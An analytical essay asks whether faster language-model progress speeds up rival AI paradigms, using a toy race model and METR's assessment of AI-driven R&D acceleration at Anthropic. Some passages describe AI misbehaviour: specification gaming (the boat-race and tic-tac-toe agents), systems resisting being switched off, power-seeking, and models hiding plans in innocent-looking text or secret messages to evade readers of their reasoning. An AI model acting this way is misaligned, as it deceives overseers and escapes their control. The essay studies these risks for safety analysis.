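# Whether progress in language models speeds up the AI paradigms that could overtake them

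## The case for language models arriving first, and the objection to it

Large language models (LLMs) are neural networks that learn first by predicting human-written text and then, usually, through further training with rewards. They are now the dominant approach to AI, but some researchers build agents that learn by trial and error and plan ahead, and others are trying to work out the human brain's learning algorithms and run them on a computer. Any of these approaches might lead to superintelligence, meaning AI that far outperforms the best humans in essentially every intellectual domain.

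The main worry about superintelligence is that it could pursue goals its makers never intended and that nobody could stop it, with human extinction as the worst outcome. Some people who share this worry have argued that large language models (LLMs) are the least dangerous route to superintelligence. According to this LLM-first argument, progress in LLMs lowers the risk because it makes the first superintelligence more likely to be LLM-based, meaning that its abilities come mainly from an LLM.

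The acceleration objection to the case for language models arriving first is that LLMs help researchers who hope to replace them with something more powerful. LLMs write code, read papers and run experiments for anybody, so faster progress in LLMs could bring the more dangerous systems sooner as well, perhaps even ahead of LLMs.

### How the systems learn

A paradigm here means a family of AI systems that share a basic learning method and architecture. Developers begin training an LLM by feeding it an enormous quantity of text and adjusting its weights, the numbers inside the network, so that it gives a higher probability to whatever word or word fragment comes next. To write, the LLM predicts a likely continuation, adds it to the text and predicts again, so its guess about what a person would write becomes what it writes. In *Foom & Doom 2* (2025), the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes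 emphasizes how odd this is. Someone listening to a speaker learns to expect certain sounds, but expecting them doesn't move the listener's own mouth. People copy others when they want to, while an LLM that has only been through this first stage of training copies without wanting anything.

Developers then use reinforcement learning, rewarding some outputs and adjusting the weights to make similar outputs more likely. The reward may be based on human raters' preferences or on an automatic check, such as whether code passes its tests. An ordinary computer program can turn the finished model into a language-model agent by calling it repeatedly with prompts to plan, act and take notes.

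A model-based reinforcement learning agent needs no human text. A programmer writes a reward function, which is code that turns events into a score. The agent learns from experience to predict what its actions will lead to (the "model" in the name) and, usually, how much reward to expect from each situation. It runs candidate plans through the model and takes the first step of the most promising one. AlphaZero, DeepMind's program for chess and Go, worked similarly, but it planned with the rules of the game, which its programmers supplied, and learned by playing against itself. Its successor, MuZero, had to learn the model too.

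Brain-like artificial general intelligence (AGI) is Byrnes's term for future general AI that uses learning algorithms similar to those of the human brain. The term doesn't cover copying a particular person's brain. In the companion essay, *Foom & Doom 1* (2025), Byrnes offers the cortex as proof that such algorithms exist. The cortex has something like 100 million similar repeating units, which start out more or less random and end up handling vision, language and the running of companies. There are dozens of conflicting theories about how this happens. Byrnes expects the machine version to be a type of model-based reinforcement learning that hasn't been invented yet, with a reward function in place of hunger, pain and the other innate drives.

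Byrnes uses an example to show how a brain-like system would differ from an LLM. In his example, a brain-like system with no social instincts watches a man stand in a queue and come away with ice cream. It learns that queueing leads to ice cream, so it will join the queue if it already wants ice cream, but watching the man doesn't make it want to queue for its own sake. An LLM trained on a thousand stories about people waiting their turn, by contrast, will write the next character as someone who waits.

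### Why language models might be safer

The plainest reason is that an LLM-based agent does much of its reasoning in words people can read. In *Language Models are a Potentially Safe Path to Human-Level AGI*, Brandes (2023) pointed out that an agent built from many model calls leaves a written record of its intermediate steps. A plan to hoard resources or hide a goal should turn up in that record, unless the whole plan fits inside a single pass through the network. Even then, the model would have to write innocent-looking text that a later call could decode, and that later call would have to continue the plan.

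Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini, two philosophers writing in the same year, made a related point about agents that store their beliefs, goals and plans as English sentences in a file. Their main example is Smallville, a simulated town that Park and colleagues populated with such agents. One character wakes up intending to run in a local election and spends the day canvassing. An observer can explain this as they would a neighbour's behaviour, by citing what the character wanted and believed. By contrast, when AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that beat the best human Go players, made its most famous move, live commentators took it for a blunder.

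Another reason is that LLMs imitate people, and most people are not ruthless schemers, so an LLM is not one by default either. Byrnes grants this, although he is far more pessimistic than the other writers here. In *Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI* (2026), he argues that an AI can accomplish something impressive only by imitating skilled humans or by searching for whatever actions will bring about an outcome. He thinks the searching produces ruthlessness, and reinforcement learning and planning algorithms are designed for this kind of search.

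Programmers have seen small versions of the problem for decades. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini retell the case of an agent playing a boat-racing game, whose designers rewarded it for hitting targets along the course. Instead of finishing the race, it circled in a lagoon, hitting the same targets again and again. In *RL and search is a terrifying way to build AGI* (2026), Byrnes recalls a tic-tac-toe player, produced by an evolutionary algorithm, that played on an unbounded board and requested moves so far away that its opponent's program crashed. Nothing was at stake in these cases, but for a system that can plan in the real world, almost any goal is easier to achieve if nobody can switch the system off. *Imitation learning is probably existentially safe* also distinguishes the small risks from imitators from the large risks from long-term planners, and suggests that regulators could treat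 the two differently.

Brandes also expected imitation to help less beyond human ability. A network that learns chess by predicting human moves ends up weaker than AlphaZero, which is not limited to human level. This argument looks less reassuring now that an LLM has disproved Erdős's unit distance conjecture, a geometry problem open since 1946. Byrnes argues, in the comments to *LLMs are (still) mostly powered by imitative learning, not RL* (2026), that mathematicians with the right background could follow the result using ideas they already had, so it falls short of building a new body of knowledge from nothing. The distinction is fair, but being anchored to human ideas is a weaker safety property than being no better than humans.

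The last reason is about goals. Suppose two language models answer questions equally well, but one can also secretly pass messages to its future self to further a plan no human would understand. Brandes saw nothing in next-word training that would favour that model. Rewarding a model for the final result of a long task is different, because it favours planning ahead.

Developers now train models heavily on checkable tasks. *Foom & Doom 2* argues, pessimistically, that this training selects for success by any means and erodes the decent behaviour models learned from human text. Byrnes's 2026 essay, however, says that such training might supply only 0.01% of the information a model absorbs, even if it used half of all training computation, and that models' written reasoning is still fairly legible. Commenters replied that even a small amount of information can determine what a model is trying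 to do. The safety premise is therefore weaker than it was in 2023, though nobody has established by how much.

### The argument for getting there with language models first

The LLM-first argument dates from 2023, the year of GPT-4 and of AutoGPT, an early and mostly unsuccessful attempt to turn GPT-4 into an agent. The reasoning is that someone will probably build superintelligence, an LLM-based one would be safer than the alternatives, and faster LLM progress makes it more likely that the LLM-based one comes first. Most people associated with the argument endorsed a narrower claim.

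Paul Christiano (2023), in *Thoughts on sharing information about language model capabilities*, called language-model agents an "unusually safe" way to build powerful AI, because each step they take is one a human would approve of, given the goal. If agents work well, a weaker model can also reach any given level of ability, and Christiano thought weaker models less likely to deceive their trainers. He also expected early work on agents to slow later progress, offsetting some of the acceleration. Agents attracted little investment in 2023, so early work would use up easy improvements that developers would otherwise have found quickly once investment surged. He guessed that bringing AI forward by a day would slow later progress by half a day, and that a day in the period of very powerful systems is worth perhaps two days in 2023, which would make the gain and loss equal. He tentatively guessed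 that the net effect is positive, but he described himself as ambivalent and strongly discouraged anyone from speeding up agents for safety's sake.

Christiano was mostly comparing agents with larger and more opaque language models, and he hardly discussed brain-like designs. He did say that a better understanding of agents has at best marginal relevance to systems that developers optimise end to end. If he is right, the ideas behind LLM agents would not help a rival paradigm much. But the acceleration objection is more about labour than ideas. An agent that writes good code can write code for a rival paradigm even if its own design offers no useful ideas.

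Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini put a number on the benefit. They started from an estimate by the philosopher Joseph Carlsmith, who multiplied four probabilities, each conditional on the ones before it and on someone building AGI:

- 0.4 that safe systems are much harder to build than equally capable systems that seek power
- 0.65 that some systems then meet inputs that set off power-seeking
- 0.4 that the power-seeking grows until it permanently disempowers humanity
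- 0.95 that this amounts to an existential catastrophe

The product is 0.099, or about 10%. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini argued that language agents shrink every factor except the last and cut the total roughly tenfold. Lowering each 0.4 to 0.16 and the 0.65 to 0.41 is enough to produce that cut, so the claim is less extreme than it sounds. But these figures are judgements rather than measurements, and they apply only to agents that actually act on plans stored in readable text.

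The same figures illustrate how much the order of arrival could matter. If a rival paradigm carries a 10% risk and an LLM-based system 1%, a policy that makes LLMs 20 percentage points more likely to come first reduces the risk by 1.8 points, provided it does nothing else. Someone who thinks, as Byrnes does, that brain-like AGI would be lethal by default would estimate a much larger reduction. The acceleration objection is that the condition may not hold, because progress in LLMs could also speed up the rival paradigm.

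Brandes came closer to recommending a push and wrote that "maybe we should actively aim for this". Brandes was specifically proposing to chain together models of about GPT-4's strength, leave those models as pure text predictors, and hold off on training bigger ones. By the end of 2024, Brandes was alarmed that the leading companies were instead using reinforcement learning to make the underlying models more capable. The proposal therefore doesn't support speeding up the LLMs of 2026.

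The boldest version of the argument, also from 2023, treated simulated evolution as the rival. Evolution has already produced human beings, and there is no obvious limit on the kinds of algorithm it could produce, nor any reason to expect people to understand them. Once computing power is cheap enough, somebody will be able to run it. Deep learning, the broader family of many-layered neural networks that includes LLMs, is currently ahead, so humanity should extend that lead, train the largest models it can and use them to solve the control problem before simulated evolution becomes feasible. The one exception to going full speed was general-purpose computing hardware, because cheaper hardware would help the evolutionary rival too. This exception implies that an input both paradigms share cannot be relied on to favour the safer one, and research labour from LLMs looks like such an input.

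In *Foom & Doom 2*, Byrnes rejects the idea of avoiding brain-like AGI by building AGI out of LLMs. He doubts that LLMs can become AGI. If they can, he thinks it will be because developers have replaced imitation with far more reinforcement learning and open-ended learning on the job, and the reasons for thinking LLMs safe would then no longer apply. He adds that such systems would probably go on to invent the more dangerous paradigm themselves. This is a serious challenge to the safety comparison, but it depends on his premise that imitation cannot take a system far beyond the human data it was trained on. One commenter on *Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI* asked why a good enough imitator of humans could not learn to invent things as humans do, social instincts included. Byrnes answered that LLMs imitate what people know at a given moment much better than they imitate the process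 of learning something new.

### The acceleration objection

A commenter made an early version of the objection in response to *AI doom from an LLM-plateau-ist perspective* (2023), another essay by Byrnes. The title refers to the hypothesis that LLM-based systems will stop improving before they reach superintelligence. Byrnes has since regretted the word "plateau", because LLMs may keep improving at some things and stay bad at others that matter, just as chess engines get stronger every year but will never take over the world. Byrnes suggested in the essay that pausing the largest LLM training runs would probably backfire if the real danger came from something other than LLMs, since researchers would turn to inventing better algorithms. The commenter replied that LLMs already help people code, write and communicate faster, so they would also speed up the search for those algorithms.

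Byrnes, who firmly expects a rival paradigm to win, agreed that this was one consideration and listed others on both sides. A pause would leave researchers with worse assistants and companies with less profit to reinvest. But huge training runs might also distract from algorithmic work, and without them more groups could afford to compete at the frontier, on ideas instead of scale. He tentatively concluded that a pause would mean more algorithmic progress, which implies that the LLM boom was holding rivals back. He later leaned toward the opposite view and expected LLM-focused pause efforts to delay superintelligence slightly, in part because of LLM-assisted research.

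The objection depends on six premises. A "rival paradigm" here means any non-LLM approach that might reach superintelligence, whether people or AI systems develop it.

1. **Better LLMs speed up AI research.** The measure is the research multiplier: how many times faster a field advances with AI help than it would without it. In *Foom & Doom 1* Byrnes puts LLMs in the same category as arXiv, Google and the programming library PyTorch, which suggests a modest figure. Others expect AI to take over most of the research. How large is the multiplier now, and how fast is it growing?
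2. **The gain reaches rival paradigms.** Help with coding is useful to everyone, but LLM research could still benefit far more than work on, say, models of the cortex. How much of the speed-up carries over?
3. **Faster research of this kind can find a rival that works.** The cortex suggests that there is something to find. Can automated research discover a new learning algorithm, or does it mainly refine known ones?
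4. **Enough of the research goes towards rivals.** Scott Alexander argues in *New Paradigms Won't Save You* (2026) that the leading companies will not risk new paradigms while enlarging LLMs still pays. Who decides what automated researchers work on, and would anyone point them elsewhere?
5. **A rival, once found, improves quickly enough to matter.** Byrnes guesses that no more than about 30 person-years of work would separate the first impressive results from superintelligence. How long would LLM-based systems keep their lead if he is wrong?
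6. **The rival's earlier arrival makes the outcome worse.** This premise borrows the safety comparison from the LLM-first argument. Does arriving first still protect anyone if an LLM-based superintelligence goes on to build a successor of a different kind?

The conclusion is that advancing LLMs brings a more dangerous superintelligence sooner, or lets it arrive first, and so can raise the risk that, according to the LLM-first argument, it should lower.

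The objection that a push on LLMs would make a rival paradigm arrive sooner is different from the objection that it would make the rival arrive first. Suppose, for illustration, that an LLM-based superintelligence would arrive in 2034 and a rival in 2040 without any special push, and that a push on LLMs moves these dates to 2032 and 2036. LLMs still arrive first, but their lead shrinks from six years to four, and people have four fewer years to learn how to make the rival safe. If the push instead moved the rival to 2031, the rival would arrive first, which is the outcome the push was meant to prevent.

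Someone can accept that LLM progress makes a rival paradigm arrive sooner and still favour pushing LLMs, if what matters most is that the first superintelligence be safe and able to deal with whatever comes after. That defence fails if LLM progress makes the rival arrive first, but this objection requires a much stronger factual claim, that LLM progress speeds up the rival more than it speeds up LLMs themselves.

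If LLM-based systems plateau and never reach superintelligence, the LLM-first argument fails, because no amount of effort can make them arrive first. LLM progress would then matter to the race only by changing when the rival paradigm arrives. The rival would arrive earlier if LLMs are useful research tools, or later if they mainly draw money and talent away from it.

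## When faster language-model progress changes which paradigm arrives first

A small model of the race can show when faster LLM progress changes which paradigm arrives first and when it only makes them all arrive sooner. The model is an original illustration with invented numbers, so its dates are not forecasts.

Suppose LLM-based systems will reach superintelligence $T_L$ years from now. A rival paradigm would need $W$ years of research at today's pace, but LLMs speed that research up. Let $m(t)$ be the rival's research multiplier $t$ years from now, relative to today's pace. It starts at 1, and a year in which it stands at 4 gets four years of work done. The rival arrives at the time $T_N$ when the accumulated work reaches $W$:

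$$\int_0^{T_N} m(t)\,dt = W$$

In the examples below $W$ is 30 unless stated otherwise, and $m$ doubles every two years. The solution is then

$$T_N = 2\log_2\left(1 + \frac{30\ln 2}{2}\right) \approx 7.0$$

Thirty years of work take seven, and by the end the field is moving about eleven times as fast as today.

That curve is steep, but some forecasts are about as steep. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) argue that AI's total cognitive labour is growing more than 500 times faster than humanity's. Once the two are equal, they expect AI to drive a century of technological progress in under ten years. The curve here fits 89 years of research into its first ten, though its decade starts today, earlier than theirs. Estimates of the present multiplier are rough. In *Notes*, a series from METR, a research group that measures AI abilities, Thomas Kwa argues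 that coding agents plausibly more than double what individual Anthropic researchers get done. The model's starting pace is today's, so it already includes any such gain.

The table gives the arrival dates for three different pushes, in years from now.

| What the push does | LLMs, before and after | Rival, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Makes all LLM progress 1.5 times faster | 8 → 5.3 | 7.0 → 5.4 |
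| Does the same, but LLMs plateau once $m$ = 4 | never | 9.3 → 8.7 |
| Makes only research help grow faster | 6.5 → 6.5 | 7.0 → 5.8 |

### If all LLM progress runs faster

Let all LLM progress run $k$ times faster, research help included. LLMs then reach superintelligence at $T_L/k$. The rival's researchers get better assistants sooner, but they also spend less time with each generation of them. With $k = 1.5$ they have eight months with models that would otherwise have been the best available for a year. Put $s = kt$, so that $s$ measures time by how far LLMs have advanced, and the rival's equation becomes

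$$\int_0^{kT_N} m(s)\,ds = kW$$

On this LLM clock, the rival has to accumulate $kW$ years of work instead of $W$, while LLMs have as far to go as before. So both dates come sooner, and the order shifts towards LLMs. If LLMs would have arrived first anyway, a push of this kind cannot change that.

If $T_L = 8$, the rival arrives first without a push, at 7.0 years. Speeding up LLMs by half, a push of 1.5, brings LLMs to 5.3 years and the rival to 5.4, so LLMs win by less than a month. The break-even push is 1.44, which is the 43.3 years of work the rival's field could have done in the eight years LLMs would have needed, divided by the 30 years of work the rival needs. A push of 1.4 would bring both dates forward by more than a year, but the rival would still arrive first.

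Faster progress lets language models arrive first, but it also leaves less time to prepare, because the first superintelligence of either kind now arrives after 5.3 years instead of 7.0. Chan and colleagues (2026) warn in *Measuring AI R&D Automation* that human and institutional responses to advanced AI may not speed up alongside AI itself.

A one-off push looks even worse. If LLMs jump a year ahead today and then progress at their usual rate, they arrive after 7 years instead of 8, and the rival arrives after 6.1 instead of 7.0. LLMs gain about five weeks on the rival, and everybody loses about eleven months of preparation. The loss would be smaller if, as Christiano suggests, early work on agents uses up easy improvements, because slower progress later would offset part of the jump. In *Thoughts on sharing information about language model capabilities*, he was open to the offset being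 anywhere from zero to nine-tenths of the jump. But the offset would also shrink the five-week gain, and he thought that faster hardware progress speeds up later progress instead of slowing it.

LLMs can also stay first but lose part of their lead. If they were only three years away, the 1.5-fold push would shorten their wait to two years and the rival's from 7.0 years to 5.4, reducing the lead from 4.0 years to 3.4.

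### If LLMs plateau

Byrnes doubts that LLMs are on a smooth path to superintelligence, but in *Foom & Doom 1* he guesses that more than 95% of the people working on AI alignment, safety and governance think they are.

Suppose he is right, and LLMs stop improving once $m$ reaches 4, which takes four years. The rival's researchers then have 21.3 years of work left, do four years of that work per year, and finish 9.3 years from now. With the 1.5-fold push, LLMs hit their ceiling after 2.7 years and the rival arrives after 8.7, seven months sooner. The order of arrival doesn't improve to offset that. The ceiling limits the damage, because even if LLMs reached it tomorrow, the rival would still need 7.5 years.

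These figures assume that nobody changes fields when LLMs stall. In *From AGI to ASI*, Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026), most of them at Google DeepMind, expect progress on one route to superintelligence to boost the others, and suggest that researchers may pursue paradigm shifts harder if scaling reaches a limit. If the rival's research effort doubled on the day LLMs plateaued, the rival would arrive after 6.7 years without the push and 5.7 with it. The push would then bring the rival's arrival forward by a full year, because LLMs would plateau sooner and the rival's research effort would therefore double sooner too.

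A real plateau might be gradual. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (Burtsev, 2026) presents a model in which progress within one paradigm gets harder as it approaches an effective limit. In this model, AI can speed up its own development dramatically for a while, but the growing difficulty then overtakes the gains. A major new architecture may move the limit. So rapid improvement in AI research driven by LLMs doesn't show that LLMs will reach superintelligence.

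### If the push improves only research help

With $T_L = 6.5$, LLMs arrive half a year before the rival. Suppose a push to improve LLMs leaves that date unchanged but makes their help with the rival's research double every 18 months instead of every 24. The rival then arrives first, after 5.8 years. Even a doubling time of 21 months would be just short enough to change the order.

The objection succeeds completely here, but it assumes that the assistants help only the rival, which is odd because LLM developers can use them too. If the remaining obstacle between LLMs and superintelligence is also research, and that research gets the same help, their 6.5 years amount to 24.6 years of work at today's pace, compared with 30 for the rival. Because LLMs have less work left, they arrive first however the multiplier changes. If it doubles every 18 months, LLMs arrive after 5.4 years and the rival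 after 5.8.

For the rival to overtake, then, LLM research assistants have to speed up the rival more than they speed up LLMs. One way this could happen is if LLM progress is limited by something the assistants can't supply. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) discusses evidence that algorithmic improvements in AI have mostly helped at large scale. In an extreme version, better algorithms stop helping altogether until developers have more computing power to train with. If LLMs are short of chips and the rival is short of ideas, a large number of artificial researchers would help the rival much more. Brain-like AGI might be such a rival, since nobody has yet invented the learning algorithm it needs.

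The other possibility is what Cunningham and colleagues call a narrow acceleration. AI could become far better at improving algorithms, and at other work that a computer can check, without similar gains in the broad abilities that matter elsewhere. LLMs would then get better at helping with research faster than they progressed towards superintelligence, much as in the example.

But the same paper gives a reason to think lopsided help would favour LLMs. It predicts bigger boosts where checking a result takes few resources, as in making a trained model run more efficiently, than where checking takes many, as in designing architectures. Tuning an existing LLM produces results that take fewer resources to check than inventing its replacement does. The paper also describes an exception that could undermine the LLM-first argument. A narrow system optimised for benchmark scores might discover algorithms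 that learn from very little data and keep learning while in use. Such algorithms might strengthen LLMs or start a rival paradigm.

### If money and talent move to the rival

More researchers can have the same effect as better tools. If a push multiplies the rival's research effort by $h$ from the start, and the extra people are as productive as those already there, the rival in effect needs only $W/h$ years of work. LLMs arrive first if

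$$\frac{kW}{h} > \int_0^{T_L} m(t)\,dt$$

where the right-hand side is the work that today's rival researchers could have done by the date LLMs would have arrived without the push.

With $T_L = 6.5$, the right-hand side is 24.6. If the push makes LLM progress 1.5 times faster, the rival wins only if its research effort also rises by more than 83%, whereas a 22% rise is enough if the push does not speed up LLMs at all. So when LLMs would otherwise win and both sides get equal help, the rival's research effort has to increase by a larger percentage than the speed of LLM progress for the rival to arrive first.

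A comment on *Thoughts on sharing information about language model capabilities* gives a reason to expect such a flow. The commenter argued that once LLM agents can compete as independent actors in much of the economy, there will be massive pressure to improve on them and no particular reason for the improvements to stay within LLMs. But LLM profits might just as easily keep people working on LLMs, in which case $h$ falls below 1 and the rival loses ground.

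If LLMs are on course to arrive first, a rival paradigm can therefore beat them only if LLMs speed up research on the rival more than research on LLMs, or if enough money and talent move to the rival. If LLMs plateau, they only need to be useful to the rival's researchers.

### When a push can change the winner

Faster LLM progress changes which paradigm arrives first only if the two would otherwise arrive at close to the same time. With $T_L = 8$ and the 1.5-fold push on all LLM progress, the order changes only if the rival needs between 29 and 43 years of research at today's pace. If it needs 100 years, LLMs arrive first even without the push, after 8 years against the rival's 10.3, and the push only brings superintelligence forward by 2.7 years. If it needs 10, the rival arrives well before LLMs either way, after 4.3 years without the push and 3.5 with it.

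Replies to Christiano raised this point in 2023, without the arithmetic. One commenter said the main question was whether people would have done the thing anyway, and gave the example of a deliberately malicious agent. In the commenter's view, testing a version of it in a controlled setting is straightforwardly good if somebody is about to build one, but building a better one that nobody would otherwise have tried is probably bad. Another commenter argued that there is less reason to push LLM agents if they are clearly the easiest path to powerful AI, and more reason if a less safe path looks about as easy. This commenter knew of no alternative that looked nearly as easy, and thought the older kinds of reinforcement learning agent suggested by some alignment researchers were a substantially harder path.

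So a supporter of the LLM-first argument has to believe that a rival is close behind or slightly ahead. Someone who thinks rivals are decades behind has little reason to worry about the acceleration objection or to want a push for faster LLM progress.

There was a similar, older debate about whole brain emulation, which means copying a particular human brain into software. Some people hoped an emulation would be a safer first superintelligence than AI designed from scratch. In *Five ways the superintelligence revolution might happen*, an article for The Conversation, the philosopher Nick Bostrom predicted that work on emulation would probably "spill over into neuromorphic AI" before it succeeded. Neuromorphic AI borrows the brain's design without copying anyone's mind. *Superintelligence 27*, a reading-group summary of a chapter of Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, lists conditions that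 make promoting emulation more attractive, including being less worried about neuromorphic AI and expecting emulation and AI to arrive at about the same time.

Brain emulation and neuromorphic AI, the paradigms in Bostrom's example, are more tightly coupled than LLMs and their rivals. Anyone trying to emulate a brain has to learn a great deal about how brains work, and a neuromorphic design needs that same knowledge. LLM developers mostly supply their rivals with labour, which they can also use themselves, so a push on LLMs can improve the order in which the paradigms arrive even while it helps the rival.

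Nobody knows $W$ precisely enough to tell whether the 1.5-fold push would change which paradigm arrives first. Someone who thinks the rival could need anything from 5 to 500 years of research, with each doubling in that range equally likely, would put the chance of that at about 9%. If a rival carries a 10% risk of catastrophe and an LLM-based system 1%, as in the earlier illustration, the possible change of order lowers the expected risk by 0.8 percentage points. The push reduces risk overall only if losing the preparation time adds less than that. The calculation treats $T_L$ as known, which it isn't, and people who think a rival is about level with LLMs will get a larger number.

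### What the model leaves out

The model takes the LLM date as given, although LLMs already speed up research on LLMs. Cunningham and colleagues ask when that loop would produce a self-sustaining acceleration, meaning that AI abilities grow ever faster with no growth in outside inputs such as human researchers or training compute. Their condition multiplies three quantities together, and the product has to exceed 1:

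- how strongly extra research effort raises algorithmic efficiency, which they put at about 1
- how strongly more capable AI raises research effort, for which they have almost no direct evidence
- how strongly algorithmic efficiency raises capability, which they put at about 6.5 when they measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, a scale that merges many benchmarks

Each extra point on the index would have to raise research productivity by about 15% (1 divided by 6.5). As a rough check, the paper uses the fourfold productivity gain that Anthropic engineers reported in a survey. Spread over the 16 points between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.8, that gain is 9% a point. The paper considers the fourfold figure very likely too high, but also expects the return per point to be rising. In a short note with the same title, Whitfill and Cunningham (2026), two of the paper's nine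 economists, call the effect of capability on algorithmic progress the most uncertain link and say they cannot rule out an extended and rapid acceleration.

A loop like this would usually help LLMs arrive first. It acts like a $k$ that keeps growing, so the rival's researchers would have less and less time with each generation of assistants before LLMs reached superintelligence. It would also bring both dates forward, possibly by a lot. The exception is the narrow acceleration, where research help improves but the LLM date barely moves.

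Burtsev's model limits how fast the feedback loop can run, because a better language model helps with research only after it has gone through a development cycle. If each gain leads to a gain twice its size one cycle later, and a cycle takes a year, the extra progress can at most double every year, however much money developers spend. Delays also slow the rival, which would arrive after 7.9 years instead of 7.0 if its researchers always got their assistants a year late.

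The smooth curve for $m$ also leaves out a possible threshold. LLMs might help modestly for years and then suddenly help much more once they can run whole research projects. In a simple forecasting model by Kwa, also in METR's notes, AI automates 99% of AI research and development in about 2032. Suppose the rival's research runs at today's pace for six years and then twenty times as fast. The rival finishes 1.2 years after the jump, so it arrives first if LLMs take longer than that to get from automating research to superintelligence. Under this assumption, the outcome depends almost entirely on how long that last stage takes, rather than on the six years before it.

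A shortage of computing power could hold the rival back even if artificial researchers are plentiful, because they need chips to run their experiments. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to estimate how far labour can replace research compute, using data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024, but the results were inconclusive. If a shortage of compute capped the rival's multiplier at 4 while LLMs kept improving, the rival would arrive after 9.3 years, and LLMs would win the eight-year race without any push. Work that LLMs cannot help with has a similar effect. If a third of the rival's 30 years consisted of such work, and researchers could not split it up, the rival would take at least ten years, whatever its multiplier.

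Some of the growth in $m$ may come from causes other than LLMs, such as cheaper chips and larger research teams. A push on LLMs would not accelerate that part of the growth, so it would speed up the rival less than the equations imply.

Finally, the model assumes that LLMs help the rival but not the reverse. Burtsev shows that research groups can together start a self-amplifying process even if none could alone. Suppose each improvement in either of two groups leads to 0.6 of a further improvement in that group and 0.5 in the other. Each group's gains would die out on their own, but together they grow by 10% a cycle. The same could happen between paradigms. LLM developers can borrow a rival's learning algorithm before the rival is finished, which would bring the LLM date forward and give the rival's researchers better assistants.

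## How much AI speeds up AI research, and whether the gain reaches other paradigms

The race model above assumes that the research multiplier keeps growing. The multiplier's current size is easier to study, and METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) gives the fullest account of it. Anthropic develops the Claude models, so the assessment covers only LLM research. It is good evidence on whether better LLMs speed up AI research, but much weaker evidence on whether the gain reaches rival paradigms.

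### What METR found at Anthropic

METR's staff worked on the assessment for 11 weeks, from 12 August to 29 October. They saw benchmark scores for unreleased models, records of training compute and algorithmic efficiency, headcounts, staff surveys and the company's spending on AI agents. They also interviewed about 15 employees, according to the blogger thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems). According to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*, METR takes no payment for such work, though AI companies give it access to their models.

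The central measurement uses Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Since October 2025, the scores of Anthropic's models have risen 1.9 times as fast as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). At the old pace, the last year's progress would have taken about two years. Overall, most of the METR staff on the project think Anthropic is probably improving its models at about twice the rate of March 2024 to October 2025, but they would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times that rate.

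That judgement applies to well-specified tasks, where a grader can check the answer, and gains on such tasks can shrink in ordinary use. In March 2026, METR found that the software's maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the AI-written code it examined that had passed a popular programming benchmark's automatic tests.

Anthropic's computing power was already growing every year before October 2025, so the earlier trend already includes the effect of steady growth in compute. Compute could have made the line steeper only if it had started to grow faster. METR had the company's training compute figures and is confident that faster growth in compute did not cause the acceleration.

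METR's best guess is that about 80% of the current acceleration comes from Anthropic's use of AI in its own research. Rodriguez explains some of the reasoning in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*. A burst of hiring, a new store of data or a research breakthrough could have started the acceleration, but none explains why it has lasted. The timing also fits, because the acceleration began around October 2025, when Claude became good enough to write code unattended for hours. METR thinks other causes played a large part at the end of 2025 and that AI's share has grown since.

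If Anthropic's pace of progress has doubled and AI accounts for 80% of the increase, AI makes its progress about 1.8 times as fast as in the earlier period. The research multiplier would be a little higher, since Anthropic's researchers already had some help from AI in 2024 and 2025. Even 1.8 is a large speedup for a tool that Byrnes put in the same category as arXiv and PyTorch only a year earlier.

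*AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) describes Anthropic's own threshold for this acceleration. The company must see or expect progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much, and automated research must plausibly be the cause. Anthropic's public risk report in August put the acceleration below a factor of two, and METR calculated 1.97 from the company's private numbers. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR judged it plausible that the models of mid-July had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. Rodriguez reports that Anthropic has since said, in the filing for its stock market listing, that it has crossed its threshold.

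The public cannot check most of this. METR submitted about 100 pages, and Anthropic removed the majority of the evidence that METR had found most informative. In a statement quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check, but said that publishing exactly what drives the speed-up "risks handing out a roadmap for others to go faster". The redactions also make the acceleration objection harder to assess, because someone who knew what was driving the speed-up could say how much of it would also help a rival paradigm.

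### What the staff say

Anthropic's employees give far higher numbers. In informal Slack polls, those using the company's best internal model said they were on average about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI. That is double the figure staff gave for Mythos 5 a few months earlier, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*.

METR treated the answers as very weak evidence. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) gives two of METR's reasons: people answered with little effort, and one person's gain is not the same as a faster company. In May, METR (2026) had criticised an earlier Anthropic staff survey for its small sample, its coarse questions and the way Anthropic had framed them.

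People are also bad at judging how much AI helps them. IBM's *本当にAIでコーディングが速くなりますか?* (roughly, "Does AI really make coding faster?") describes a 2025 trial in which METR randomly assigned the tasks of 16 experienced programmers to be done with or without AI. The programmers took 19% longer with AI, but afterwards believed it had made them 20% faster. The tools have improved a lot since, so the 19% figure is out of date, but there is no reason to think people have become better at judging the effect of AI on their own work.

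Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* applies a stricter reading to the fourfold gain that staff reported in April. On this reading, the company would have to value its AI as much as having employees who did four hours of work in every hour, including meetings and thinking. The post calls a gain of that size very unlikely.

### Other readings of the benchmark scores

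The estimate of 1.9 depends on how the benchmarks are analysed. It ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 across the different methods, and falls to 1.4 when the analysis includes models from other companies, as Lorica (2026) points out in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*. METR suggests that Anthropic may have been catching up with its competitors, or may have tuned its models less closely to the tests.

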